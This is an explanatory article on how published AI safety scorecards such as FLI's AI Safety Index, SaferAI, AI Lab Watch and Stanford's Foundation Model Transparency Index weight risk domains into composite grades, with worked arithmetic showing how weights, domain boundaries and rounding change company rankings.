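# Weighting risk domains into composite safety scores for AI companies

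## What a composite safety score is

A composite safety score is one number or letter that sums up how an AI company handles safety across several areas, or domains, such as preparation for catastrophic risk, harm to present-day users and openness with the public. The organisations that publish these scores assess a group of companies on the same list of safety practices, sorted by domain. The published assessment is called a scorecard.

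The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, an overall grade of C+. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The overall grade is an average over six domains, in which Anthropic's grades ranged from D+ to B+. The highest was for information sharing, which includes publishing the standing instructions given to its models and reporting serious incidents to governments. The lowest was for existential safety, which covers its plans for keeping control of future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The other four grades ran from C+ to B.

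Anthropic's overall grade of C+ means that FLI's reviewers thought its practices middling against an absolute standard. Its average was 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4.0, a C+ 2.3 and an F 0. That was the highest average of the nine companies in the index, and no other company scored above 2.28. The overall grade doesn't show that Anthropic got a D+ for existential safety. A company with a C+ in all six domains would have the same overall grade, but someone whose main worry is losing control of advanced AI would presumably feel very differently about the two. That person would also want to know that no company got a higher grade than D+ for existential safety, and that OpenAI got a D+ too.

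### From indicators to a grade

Organisations build scorecards in roughly the same steps. The organisation chooses its domains and then its indicators, the smallest items it assesses, such as whether a company publishes a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers score the companies on the evidence. If the results come in different units, someone has to put them on a common scale. The organisation gives each domain a weight, its share of the composite score, and combines the domain scores, usually by averaging. Some organisations then convert the number into a letter grade.

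Suppose a scorecard rates two invented companies, Alder and Birch, in three domains. For brevity, each domain uses one kind of evidence. A panel rates each company's preparation for catastrophic risk from 0 to 4. For current harms, testers send each company's model 100 harmful requests and count the refusals. For transparency, they count how many of ten safety documents the company publishes. Dividing each result by its maximum and multiplying by 100 puts it on the common scale.

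| Domain | Alder, raw | Birch, raw | Alder, 0–100 | Birch, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation for catastrophic risk | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 75 | 25 |
| Current harms | 60 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 60 | 80 |
| Transparency | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 40 | 90 |

The conversion already involves a judgement, because it makes one point from the panel count as much as 25 extra refusals or two and a half documents.

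With equal weights, the composite scores are:

- Alder: (75 + 60 + 40) / 3 = 58.3
- Birch: (25 + 80 + 90) / 3 = 65.0

Birch leads. If the scorecard awards a B from 60 upwards and a C from 50, Birch has a B and Alder a C. Now suppose the organisation decides that catastrophic risk deserves twice the weight of either of the other domains, so that the weights become 50%, 25% and 25%:

- Alder: 0.5 × 75 + 0.25 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 62.5
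- Birch: 0.5 × 25 + 0.25 × 80 + 0.25 × 90 = 55.0

Alder leads, and the two companies have swapped letters without either of them doing anything.

Let *w* be the weight on catastrophic risk, with the rest split evenly between the other two domains. Alder averages 50 on those two and Birch 85, so Alder's composite is 75*w* + 50(1 − *w*) and Birch's is 25*w* + 85(1 − *w*). The composites are equal at the break-even weight, *w* = 35/85, or about 41%. Two organisations with the same evidence would therefore rank the companies in opposite orders if one chose a weight of 40% and the other 42%, and it is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to justify one of those weights over the other.

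Changing the weights could reverse the ranking only because each company outscores the other in at least one domain. If Birch had scored at least as high as Alder in all three, no choice of weights would have put Alder ahead. The formula also matters. An average allows Birch's 90 for transparency to offset its 25 on catastrophic risk, but some other formulas do not.

The last step, converting the number to a letter, also involves a choice. Anthropic scored 2.66, and a B- is worth 2.7. The letters in FLI's table are consistent with rounding down, but rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B-. OpenAI's 2.28 is also close to a boundary, and FLI's full report lists it as a C in the table and a C+ in the text.

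### Who publishes the scorecards

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes its index about twice a year, and the July 2026 edition was the fourth. Its staff collect public documents, news reports and test results on 37 indicators and send each company a survey, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts in AI research and governance then grade the companies, though not every expert grades every domain. FLI writes for policymakers and the general public, and openly aims to put pressure on companies. Competition may reward profit over safety, and FLI intends visible, comparable grades to counter that incentive.

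SaferAI, a nonprofit specialising in risk management, assesses only companies' frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which they set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their most advanced models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of these documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are meant for regulators, investors, campaigners and businesses that build on the models, as well as the companies themselves, which get a suggested improvement for every criterion. Because SaferAI takes the documents at face value, a company that promises a lot and does little can score well. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the third-highest scorer.

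Zach Stein-Perlman, whose concern is extreme risk, created AI Lab Watch on his own. Its categories include publishing safety research, protecting model parameters (the trained numbers that make up a model) from theft, and preparing for models that scheme (pretend to go along with their developers while working to gain power). Stein-Perlman weighted the criteria by their importance for safety and by how much they reveal about a company, and was unusually frank in describing the scores and weights as largely judgement calls. He has not maintained the site since September 2025, so it is now useful mainly as a record of where companies stood then.

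Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project with contributors from Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which companies build their products. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators covering what goes into a model, the model itself and its use after release. The index measures disclosure, and safety only indirectly. For example, a company earns the point for carbon emissions by publishing the figure, however large it is. But many of the indicators, such as those on risk evaluations, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, overlap with those of the safety scorecards. The team hopes that policymakers, journalists, customers and investors will use the results.

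### The dispute over a single number

A composite safety score is an example of what statisticians call a composite indicator. Statisticians were debating these indicators, mostly ones about countries, long before anyone graded AI companies. Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in a report for the European Commission, adopted a definition on which the parts of a composite indicator share no meaningful unit and "there is no obvious way of weighting these sub-indicators". That is more or less the main objection to using them. Non-aggregators concluded that the final figure has no statistical meaning and that statisticians should publish only the parts. Aggregators replied that hardly anyone reads the parts.

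The best-known convert to combined figures was the economist Amartya Sen. He had been a leading critic of them, but changed his mind because of the attention and debate generated by the Human Development Index, the United Nations measure that merges income, schooling and life expectancy. Sen thought separate figures would not have had that success. His argument is about the usefulness of a combined figure and doesn't settle what the figure means. The OECD argued similarly in 2003, predicting that people would go on making composite indicators "despite their many deficiencies" because they are useful (quoted in Charles, 2022, *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy*). Five years later it published the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written jointly with the European Commission's research centre, to help people make better ones.

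Scores for AI companies are useful first because they help readers navigate a large amount of material. Nine companies and 37 indicators make 333 items to compare, and SaferAI's explanations of its scores run to more than 100,000 words. When a commenter complained about the percentages on AI Lab Watch, one of the site's designers, posting as habryka, answered that without them readers would face a huge amount of prose, and that readers could see from the numbers where companies differ most. This is a good reason to score each domain, but a weaker reason to add the scores together.

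The argument from public pressure depends more on the total, because a league table ranks companies in a single order. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. The Stanford index offers some direct evidence. Every company that the team assessed in both 2023 and 2024 published something new for the second edition, and on average companies disclosed new information on 16.6 of the 100 indicators. But the team had also begun asking companies to submit reports, so it is hard to know how much of this was due to the score. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025.

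Journalists do not seem to rely on the overall grade. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported FLI's grades and the changes in rank, but its headline was about broken commitments. Fortune (2025), covering the previous edition, singled out the row of Ds and Fs for existential safety as perhaps the most glaring result. When a publisher prints the domain grades beside the total, some of the pressure on companies can come from the domain grades.

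A single number also lets readers follow a company over time, provided the method stays the same. In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), Anthropic scored 2.64 and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 1.23. A year later they scored 2.66 and 0.65. By then the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military use, and the panel had gained a new member. Changes like these could easily shift a score by 0.02, so Anthropic's two scores are best treated as the same. They are much less likely to explain xAI's fall. The Stanford team changed more between editions, rewriting its indicators and adding new companies in 2025. The new companies explain at most part of the drop in the average score, because six of the companies scored in both years lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral.

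But a composite score loses information, as Anthropic's C+ illustrates, and reporting it to two decimal places implies more precision than a panel's letter grades can support. FLI places the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud fifth and sixth, with 0.88 and 0.87. FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, but suppose five reviewers graded a domain and one of them had given Alibaba Cloud a D+ instead of a D, a difference of 0.3 points. The domain average would rise by 0.3 / 5 = 0.06 and the overall score by 0.06 / 6 = 0.01, which would close the gap.

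Percentages are also hard to interpret. A reader of Stein-Perlman (2025), *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody in the thread answered. SaferAI partly answers this by defining the steps of its scale for each criterion. A score of 25% means that a framework partially addresses the point with limited information, and 50% means that it does so moderately, with important gaps. But these definitions don't apply to an average of 65 such judgements. Anthropic's 34% could come from moderate work on most criteria or from excellent work on a third of them and none on the rest. Stein-Perlman did not "feel great about the numbers" either, but kept them, judging them much better than nothing and better than any existing substitute.

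Saisana and Tarantola also list the danger that a badly built composite can mislead policymakers. The usual safeguard is sensitivity analysis, which means recalculating the score under other reasonable choices and checking which conclusions still hold. For Alder and Birch, this takes one line of algebra and shows that neither company has a secure lead. Real scorecards have more domains and more complicated formulas, but anyone with the published domain scores can run the same check.

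## How the published scorecards calculate an overall grade

All four scorecards average scores across items, and readers can check most of the totals with simple arithmetic. The scorecards differ in which items they include and in who decides how much each one counts. FLI lets its reviewers decide part of the weighting. SaferAI and Stein-Perlman assign each item a weight, and the Stanford team gives every indicator one point.

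### Averaging a panel's grades

In FLI's scorecard, a reviewer reads the evidence on a domain and gives each company a single letter grade for the whole domain. FLI converts the letters to points and averages the reviewers' grades to get the company's domain score. It then averages the six domain scores, so each domain counts for one sixth of the overall grade.

For the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gathered evidence up to 3 June and sorted it into a grading sheet for each domain. Each sheet shows what the indicators cover, why they matter, and what FLI found about each company. It describes the grades in absolute terms, so a reviewer can fail every company. FLI also gave reviewers summaries of the relevant Chinese, European and American rules as background, not as a marking scheme, and encouraged them to use their own judgement.

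The 37 indicators are divided unevenly among six domains: ten in information sharing, nine in current harms, six in risk assessment, and four each in safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. No indicator has a fixed weight within its domain, so a reviewer may treat any of them as decisive or trivial. The indicators for information sharing, for example, range from whether a company publishes the standing instructions given to its models to whether it answered FLI's own survey.

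How a reviewer weights the evidence within a domain can change the overall grade. Suppose a reviewer thinks a company deserves a B (3.0) for its safety test results and a D (1.0) for its record of real-world incidents. If the two count equally, the domain grade is 2.0. If the tests count three times as much as the incidents, it is 0.75 × 3.0 + 0.25 × 1.0 = 2.5, and with the weights reversed it is 1.5. The last two grades differ by a full point. If every reviewer made the same shift, the overall grade would change by 1/6 of a point, or about 0.17. That is less than the 0.27-point gap between OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July 2026, but many times the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

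Reviewers also do not have to apply the same weights to every company. In the July 2026 edition, FLI found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had reversed earlier bans on military use of AI, but it reported that the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. They may have considered it for the others without saying so, which people outside the panel cannot check.

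Averaging can also hide disagreement about what the evidence means. On governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. If one reviewer gave an F for the lack of evidence and another gave a C- because no retaliation had been reported, the average would be 0.85, which FLI would publish as a D-.

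In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the domain scores to two decimal places, so readers can reproduce the totals for that edition, which covered eight companies and 35 indicators.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.18 (B) | 2.43 (C+) | 2.65 (C+) | 1.22 (D) | 2.82 (B-) | 3.74 (A-) | 2.67 (C+) |
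| OpenAI | 3.00 (B) | 1.77 (C-) | 2.55 (C+) | 1.00 (D) | 2.54 (C+) | 3.00 (B) | 2.31 (C+) |
| Google DeepMind | 2.68 (C+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.45 (C+) | 1.15 (D) | 1.80 (C-) | 2.28 (C) | 2.08 (C) |
| xAI | 1.18 (D) | 0.57 (F) | 1.50 (D+) | 0.40 (F) | 1.20 (D) | 2.20 (C) | 1.17 (D) |
| Z.ai | 1.50 (D+) | 1.00 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | 0.33 (F) | 1.08 (D) | 1.92 (C-) | 1.12 (D) |
| Meta | 1.18 (D) | 1.33 (D+) | 1.62 (D+) | 0.33 (F) | 1.28 (D) | 0.85 (D-) | 1.10 (D) |
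| DeepSeek | 1.00 (D) | 1.67 (D+) | 0.55 (F) | 0.00 (F) | 1.14 (D) | 1.74 (C-) | 1.02 (D) |
| Alibaba Cloud | 1.00 (D) | 1.43 (D+) | 0.55 (F) | 0.00 (F) | 1.34 (D+) | 1.54 (D+) | 0.98 (D-) |

For Anthropic, the calculation is:

(3.18 + 2.43 + 2.65 + 1.22 + 2.82 + 3.74) / 6 = 16.04 / 6 = 2.67

The other seven totals also match to within 0.01. All 48 domain letter grades are also consistent with rounding down; for example, Google DeepMind's 2.68 for risk assessment is a C+.

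The decimals also suggest how many people graded each domain. Each letter grade is worth a whole number of tenths, so an average of five grades is always a multiple of 0.02. All eight governance scores are multiples of 0.02, which suggests five graders. The scores for current harms all fit an average of three grades (Anthropic's 2.43 is 7.3 / 3, rounded), although six would also fit. In a domain with three graders, each grader accounts for 1/18 of a company's overall score, compared with 1/30 in a domain with five.

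For July 2026, FLI gives the domain grades only as letters. The last column below is a recalculation that averages the point values of those letters.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Published overall | Average of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 (C+) | 2.55 |
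| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.28 (C) | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 2.01 (C) | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 (D+) | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 (D-) | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 (D-) | 0.68 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 (F) | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.47 (F) | 0.23 |
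| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.33 (F) | 0.12 |

Averaging Anthropic's letter grades, for example, gives (2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The recalculated score is lower than the published one for every company, as would happen if FLI rounds scores down to assign letters. The gap is widest for Z.ai, which has three Fs. An F counts as 0 in the recalculation but can represent any score up to just under 0.7.

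Totals calculated from the letter grades would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai, but Z.ai has the higher published total. The two companies have the same letter in every domain except governance, where Alibaba Cloud's is better, so Z.ai must have earned more points in at least one domain where their letters match. The December scores are therefore better for testing other weights, although the evidence behind them stops in November 2025.

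### Weighting written criteria

FLI's four indicators for safety frameworks are risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. FLI took these indicators and much of the evidence from SaferAI, but its own reviewers did the grading. On SaferAI's scorecard, these four are the domains and make up the entire grade.

Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers and works out how they could lead to harm. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which measurements would show that it had reached that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes the decisions and who checks them. Each domain counts for a quarter of the total.

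The domains contain 65 indicators, which SaferAI calls criteria, each with a checklist. One indicator is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept in each area, for example as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from a biological weapon. The possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the point, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 75% if it covers it in substantial detail with minor gaps, and 100% only if it meets the highest possible standard. The steps are smaller at the two ends because Stelling and colleagues thought that distinguishing no mention from a passing mention takes more precision than placing a framework in the middle of the range. They also give less credit for saying that a company "may consider" something than for a firm promise.

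One researcher scored the first three domains and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. The published scores are therefore ones the team agreed on, whereas FLI's domain scores are averages of grades that may differ widely.

SaferAI then takes weighted averages at each level. Governance, for example, has six parts: decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. Audit, in turn, has separate indicators for internal and external auditors. SaferAI sets the weights by its own assessment of importance and lists them in an appendix.

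An indicator's share of the overall score is its own weight multiplied by the weights of the categories that contain it. Governance has a weight of 25%, so an indicator that made up a tenth of the governance score would make up 0.25 × 0.10 = 2.5% of the total. One governance indicator covers whether a company has an executive in charge of risk. Anthropic scores 75% on it and the median company scores 0%. With a 2.5% weight, it would add 75 × 0.025 = 1.9 points to Anthropic's total, which is more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

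For some indicators, SaferAI takes the higher of two scores instead of averaging them, because a company can reach the same goal in two ways. For example, a company with weak internal testing can still get full marks if it commits to rigorous testing by outsiders. A company that scores 25% on one route and 75% on the other gets 75% rather than 50%.

The latest version of the paper has these results:

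| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
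| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| *Median* | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| *Peer ceiling* | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

A simple average of SaferAI's four domain scores gives Anthropic (26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 34.25 and OpenAI 33.25. All twelve averages match the published totals, allowing for rounding. Google DeepMind's average is 20.5, while SaferAI published 20, presumably because it rounded the domain scores for the table but not for the calculation.

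The table is more useful for understanding the formula than for comparing the companies today, because it covers Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026, and SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026.

The last row, the peer ceiling, is the score a hypothetical company would get if it matched the highest score among the twelve companies on every indicator. For the indicator on having an executive in charge of risk, for example, SaferAI uses Anthropic's 75%. Combined with the usual weights, these scores give a peer ceiling of 54%, three times the median. Picking the best score in each domain instead of on each indicator would give only (32 + 28 + 41 + 49) / 4 = 37.5%, so the best commitments are evidently spread across different companies, even within a single domain.

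Stelling and colleagues take the ceiling as a sign that companies could score much higher without waiting for new methods. It does show that at least one company has been willing to make each of these commitments, but it is less certain that one company could make them all. The ceiling is probably also slightly too high, because when twelve scores depend on judgement, the highest is more likely than the rest to be one where the scorer was generous.

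Stein-Perlman used the same kind of formula for AI Lab Watch, with weights on the indicators and on the domains, but he gave the seven domains very different weights. These are the scores from July 2025:

| Domain | Weight | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 44% | 29% | 32% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
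| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 3% | 8% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 28% | 0% | 15% | 8% |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 12% | 4% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 3% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 35% | 13% | 32% | 0% | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Planning | 6% | 14% | 26% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
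| **Overall** | 100% | 27% | 21% | 17% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 1% |

Risk assessment has the largest weight and mainly covers testing models for dangerous capabilities. The security domain focuses on protection against the most capable state hackers, and the safety research domain includes help for outside researchers.

To get Anthropic's total on AI Lab Watch, multiply each domain score by its weight and add the results:

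- Risk assessment: 0.27 × 44 = 11.88
- Scheming risk prevention: 0.21 × 3 = 0.63
- Boosting safety research: 0.14 × 68 = 9.52
- Misuse prevention: 0.12 × 12 = 1.44
- Preparation for extreme security: 0.12 × 3 = 0.36
- Risk information sharing: 0.08 × 35 = 2.80
- Planning: 0.06 × 14 = 0.84

The sum is 27.47, which Stein-Perlman published as 27%. Risk assessment and safety research account for 21.40 of those points, or 78%, although their weights total only 41%. Scheming risk prevention has the second-largest weight but adds almost nothing, because Anthropic scored 3% on it.

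The same calculation gives 21.03 for Google DeepMind, 17.40 for OpenAI and 4.61 for Meta, all in line with the published totals. DeepSeek comes to 1.54, while the site lists 1%, a difference that rounding in the domain scores could explain. xAI and Microsoft both round to 3%, but xAI gets 2.24 of its 2.93 points from sharing information about risks, while Microsoft gets 2.10 of its 2.85 from safety research.

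### Counting points

The Stanford index has the simplest formula. Its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), describes the index as a composite of 100 small indicators, each concrete enough for a scorer to decide whether a company satisfies it. A company gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, so its score is both a count and a percentage.

In the 2025 edition, each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good enough disclosure. Wan and colleagues gathered the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies, including Anthropic and xAI, because they had no report from those companies. They used AI agents to help search and manually checked everything the agents found. The team also discussed the results with companies, which could clarify their practices or disclose more. Companies that wrote their own reports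 and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, so the total partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise.

The thirteen companies earned 529 of the 1,300 available points between them, an average of 40.69. Their scores fall into three groups:

| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM (95), Writer, AI21 Labs (66) | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
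| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney (14), xAI (14) | 15 |

Giving every indicator one point weights each topic by the number of indicators the team writes about it. The 2025 list has 100 indicators, so each counts for 1% of the total. Of these, 34 are on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. Twelve indicators cover how a company acquires its training data, while five cover the model's risks, including risk evaluations by the company and by outsiders. A company gets as much credit for disclosing how much water it used in training as for disclosing how it protects its model parameters from theft.

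The weights also change whenever the team revises the list. In 2023 and 2024 the three domains had 32, 33 and 35 indicators. For 2025 the team merged its groups on risks, limitations and trustworthiness into one and expanded its coverage of training data. The weight of the model domain therefore fell from 33% to 30% without anyone having to set a new one.

### Who sets the weights

An outsider can trace a company's total on the Stanford index back to individual practices, and its total on SaferAI's scorecard back to the quotations from a framework that support each score. They can trace a Future of Life Institute (FLI) grade only as far as the domain scores. Readers can see the evidence that reviewers had and some of their comments, but not how a reviewer got from ten indicators to a B-. FLI acknowledges a tension between letting experts weigh the indicators as they see fit and keeping the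 grades consistent across reviewers and domains.

| Scorecard | Who sets the weights | Within a domain | Between domains | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | Each reviewer within a domain, FLI between domains | Reviewer's discretion | One sixth each | Only the weights between domains |
| SaferAI | SaferAI's researchers | Weighted indicators, 65 in all | One quarter each | Yes |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Weighted indicators | From 6% to 27% | Yes, for the domains |
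| Foundation Model Transparency Index | The Stanford-led team, by choosing the indicators | One point per indicator | 34%, 30% and 36%, from the number of indicators | Yes, through the list of indicators |

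## How domain boundaries, grading scales and spread change a weight's effect

A stated weight is the number in a scorecard's formula, such as the one sixth that FLI gives each of its domains. A domain's effective influence is how far it moves the composite scores or the order of the companies. Domains with the same stated weight can differ in influence. If FLI had left existential safety out of its December 2025 index and averaged the other five domains, all eight companies would have stayed in the same order. If it had left out information sharing instead, Meta would have risen from sixth to fourth, with an average of 1.15 (5.74 / 5), ahead of xAI at 0.97 (4.85 / 5) and Z.ai at 0.96 (4.79 / 5).

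### Which domain an indicator belongs to

FLI sets no weights for individual indicators, but suppose a reviewer weighs all the indicators in a domain evenly. Each one then gets an equal share of that domain's sixth. For July 2026 the shares are:

| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Existential safety, governance, safety frameworks | 4 in each | 1/6 ÷ 4 = 4.2% |
| Risk assessment | 6 | 1/6 ÷ 6 = 2.8% |
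| Current harms | 9 | 1/6 ÷ 9 = 1.9% |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1/6 ÷ 10 = 1.7% |

Supporting outside safety researchers, an existential safety indicator, would count two and a half times as much as reporting serious incidents to governments, an information sharing indicator. FLI probably didn't choose this ratio, which follows from how many other indicators share each domain. Giving all 37 indicators the same 2.7% weight would be no less arbitrary, and would raise information sharing to 27% of the grade and cut existential safety to 11%.

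Moving an indicator to another domain therefore changes its weight. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) counted lobbying on AI safety rules as one of five governance indicators, which gave it an even share of 1/6 × 1/5 = 3.3%. By December FLI had renamed it policy engagement and moved it to information sharing, which had ten indicators, so its share halved to 1.7%. The share of each of the four indicators that stayed in governance rose from 3.3% to 4.2%.

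The real drop was probably larger, because FLI reported that reviewers in July 2025 had treated companies' policy work as a significant factor in their governance grades. They credited Anthropic and the head of xAI for supporting regulation, and marked down OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for lobbying against it. After the move, all five governance scores shifted in the direction one would expect:

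| Company | Policy work in July 2025 | Governance, July 2025 | Governance, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Credited | 3.70 | 2.82 | −0.88 |
| xAI | Credited | 1.85 | 1.20 | −0.65 |
| OpenAI | Marked down | 1.70 | 2.54 | +0.84 |
| Google DeepMind | Marked down | 1.00 | 1.80 | +0.80 |
| Meta | Marked down | 0.85 | 1.28 | +0.43 |

Other changes between the two editions could explain some of the gains. According to the Future of Life Institute, one reviewer thought OpenAI's restructuring had turned out far better than expected, Google DeepMind had disclosed details of its whistleblowing policy, and two new reviewers had joined the panel. But Anthropic's score fell by almost a full point even though it had also disclosed more about its whistleblowing policy, so the move probably explains a good part of the pattern.

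A practice that outsiders can't observe gets no weight. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chooses indicators partly by whether enough public evidence exists, and companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting their model parameters from theft. FLI calls this practice critical but says it cannot assess it, so the spending has a weight of zero. FLI looks instead at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. That is a poor substitute, since a company could test carefully whether its model helps hackers and still keep the model on a badly defended server. Promises about security do affect the score, because reviewers consider them when they grade safety frameworks.

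AI Lab Watch handled the same problem differently. It gave preparation for extreme security 12% of the total and scored companies on public information. No company got more than 5%. A company with excellent but secret defences would lose points on that scorecard, while on FLI's it would have no advantage over a careless competitor.

In December 2025, FLI dropped two tests of how well models resist attack because it could not repeat them on newer models. With equal weights, the two tests had made up 2/8 of the current harms domain, or 4.2% of the overall grade. FLI added a set of benchmarks that partly overlaps with them, but the set counted as one of seven indicators and made up only 2.4% of the overall grade.

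### When indicators overlap

If two indicators measure the same practice, the practice gets the weight of both. This double counting can give a practice a large weight that the formula doesn't show. Three of FLI's four governance indicators are about whistleblowing: whether the company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees can speak up in practice. If weight is split evenly, these three make up 3/4 × 1/6 = 12.5% of the overall grade. A company that keeps its policy secret does badly on the first indicator and makes it hard for reviewers to give it credit on the second.

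Overlaps also occur across domains. The information sharing domain has an indicator for signing the safety commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit. In the safety frameworks domain, reviewers in July 2026 also gave four companies that had no framework some credit for signing relevant commitments. At even weights, going from an F to an A on the Seoul indicator adds 4.0 / 60 = 0.07 to a company's composite score. If credit for a signature also lifts the company's safety frameworks grade from F to D-, that adds another 0.7 / 6 = 0.12, more than the indicator itself adds.

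Some double counting is defensible. Whistleblowing may well deserve an eighth of the grade, given how much about these companies outsiders can learn only from employees. But FLI doesn't argue for that figure, and a reader who sees "governance, one sixth" has no reason to suspect it. A practice's full weight is how much the composite would change if a company abandoned the practice, counting every indicator affected.

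### From letters to points and back

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) converts its reviewers' letter grades into points on the scale that American universities use. An F is worth 0, a D- 0.7, a D 1.0, a D+ 1.3, and so on up to 4.3 for an A+. Each step above D- adds 0.3 or 0.4 points, but the step from F to D- adds 0.7 because the scale has no F+. FLI's current web page lists only whole letters, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, so it does not show this larger step.

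The large step from F to D- can decide which of two companies leads. Suppose one company gets a D- in each of two domains and another gets an F and a D+. The first averages (0.7 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.70 and the second averages (0 + 1.3) / 2 = 0.65, so the first leads. If every step counted the same, the first would average one step above an F and the second one and a half, so the second would lead.

FLI seems to have borrowed a familiar scale. One could defend the large step by saying that doing something is much better than doing nothing, but FLI doesn't make that argument. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, criticise the general practice of assigning arbitrary numbers to scores that show only a ranking. A B is better than a C, and a C is better than a D, but the letters don't show whether the two differences are equal, and a weighted average depends on the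 size of each difference.

The 0.7-point step from F to D- matters most for the lowest-ranked companies. In July 2026, 18 of the 54 domain grades were Fs, all of them given to the six lowest-ranked companies. If one of a domain's five reviewers changes an F to a D-, the company's overall score rises by 0.7 / 5 / 6 = 0.023. A change from D- to D adds only 0.010.

When FLI converts the averages back into letters, it seems to have rounded down from the start. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), gave Google DeepMind a D+ for a score of 1.55 and Meta an F for 0.65. Both were closer to the next grade up. Across the four editions, FLI's main tables contain 30 overall grades, and all 30 fit the rule. Rounding to the nearest grade would have raised 15 of them:

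- December 2024: 2 of 6
- July 2025: 4 of 7
- December 2025: 3 of 8
- July 2026: 6 of 9

The 42 domain grades in the detailed results for July 2025 also fit. The summary table for that edition gives DeepSeek a D for current harms, apparently by mistake. The detailed results give it a D- and a score of 0.85.

Rounding scores down to letter grades makes small changes near a boundary look important and hides larger ones elsewhere. Between December 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 and it lost its C+. Alibaba Cloud's score fell by 0.11, almost four times as much, but its grade stayed at D-.

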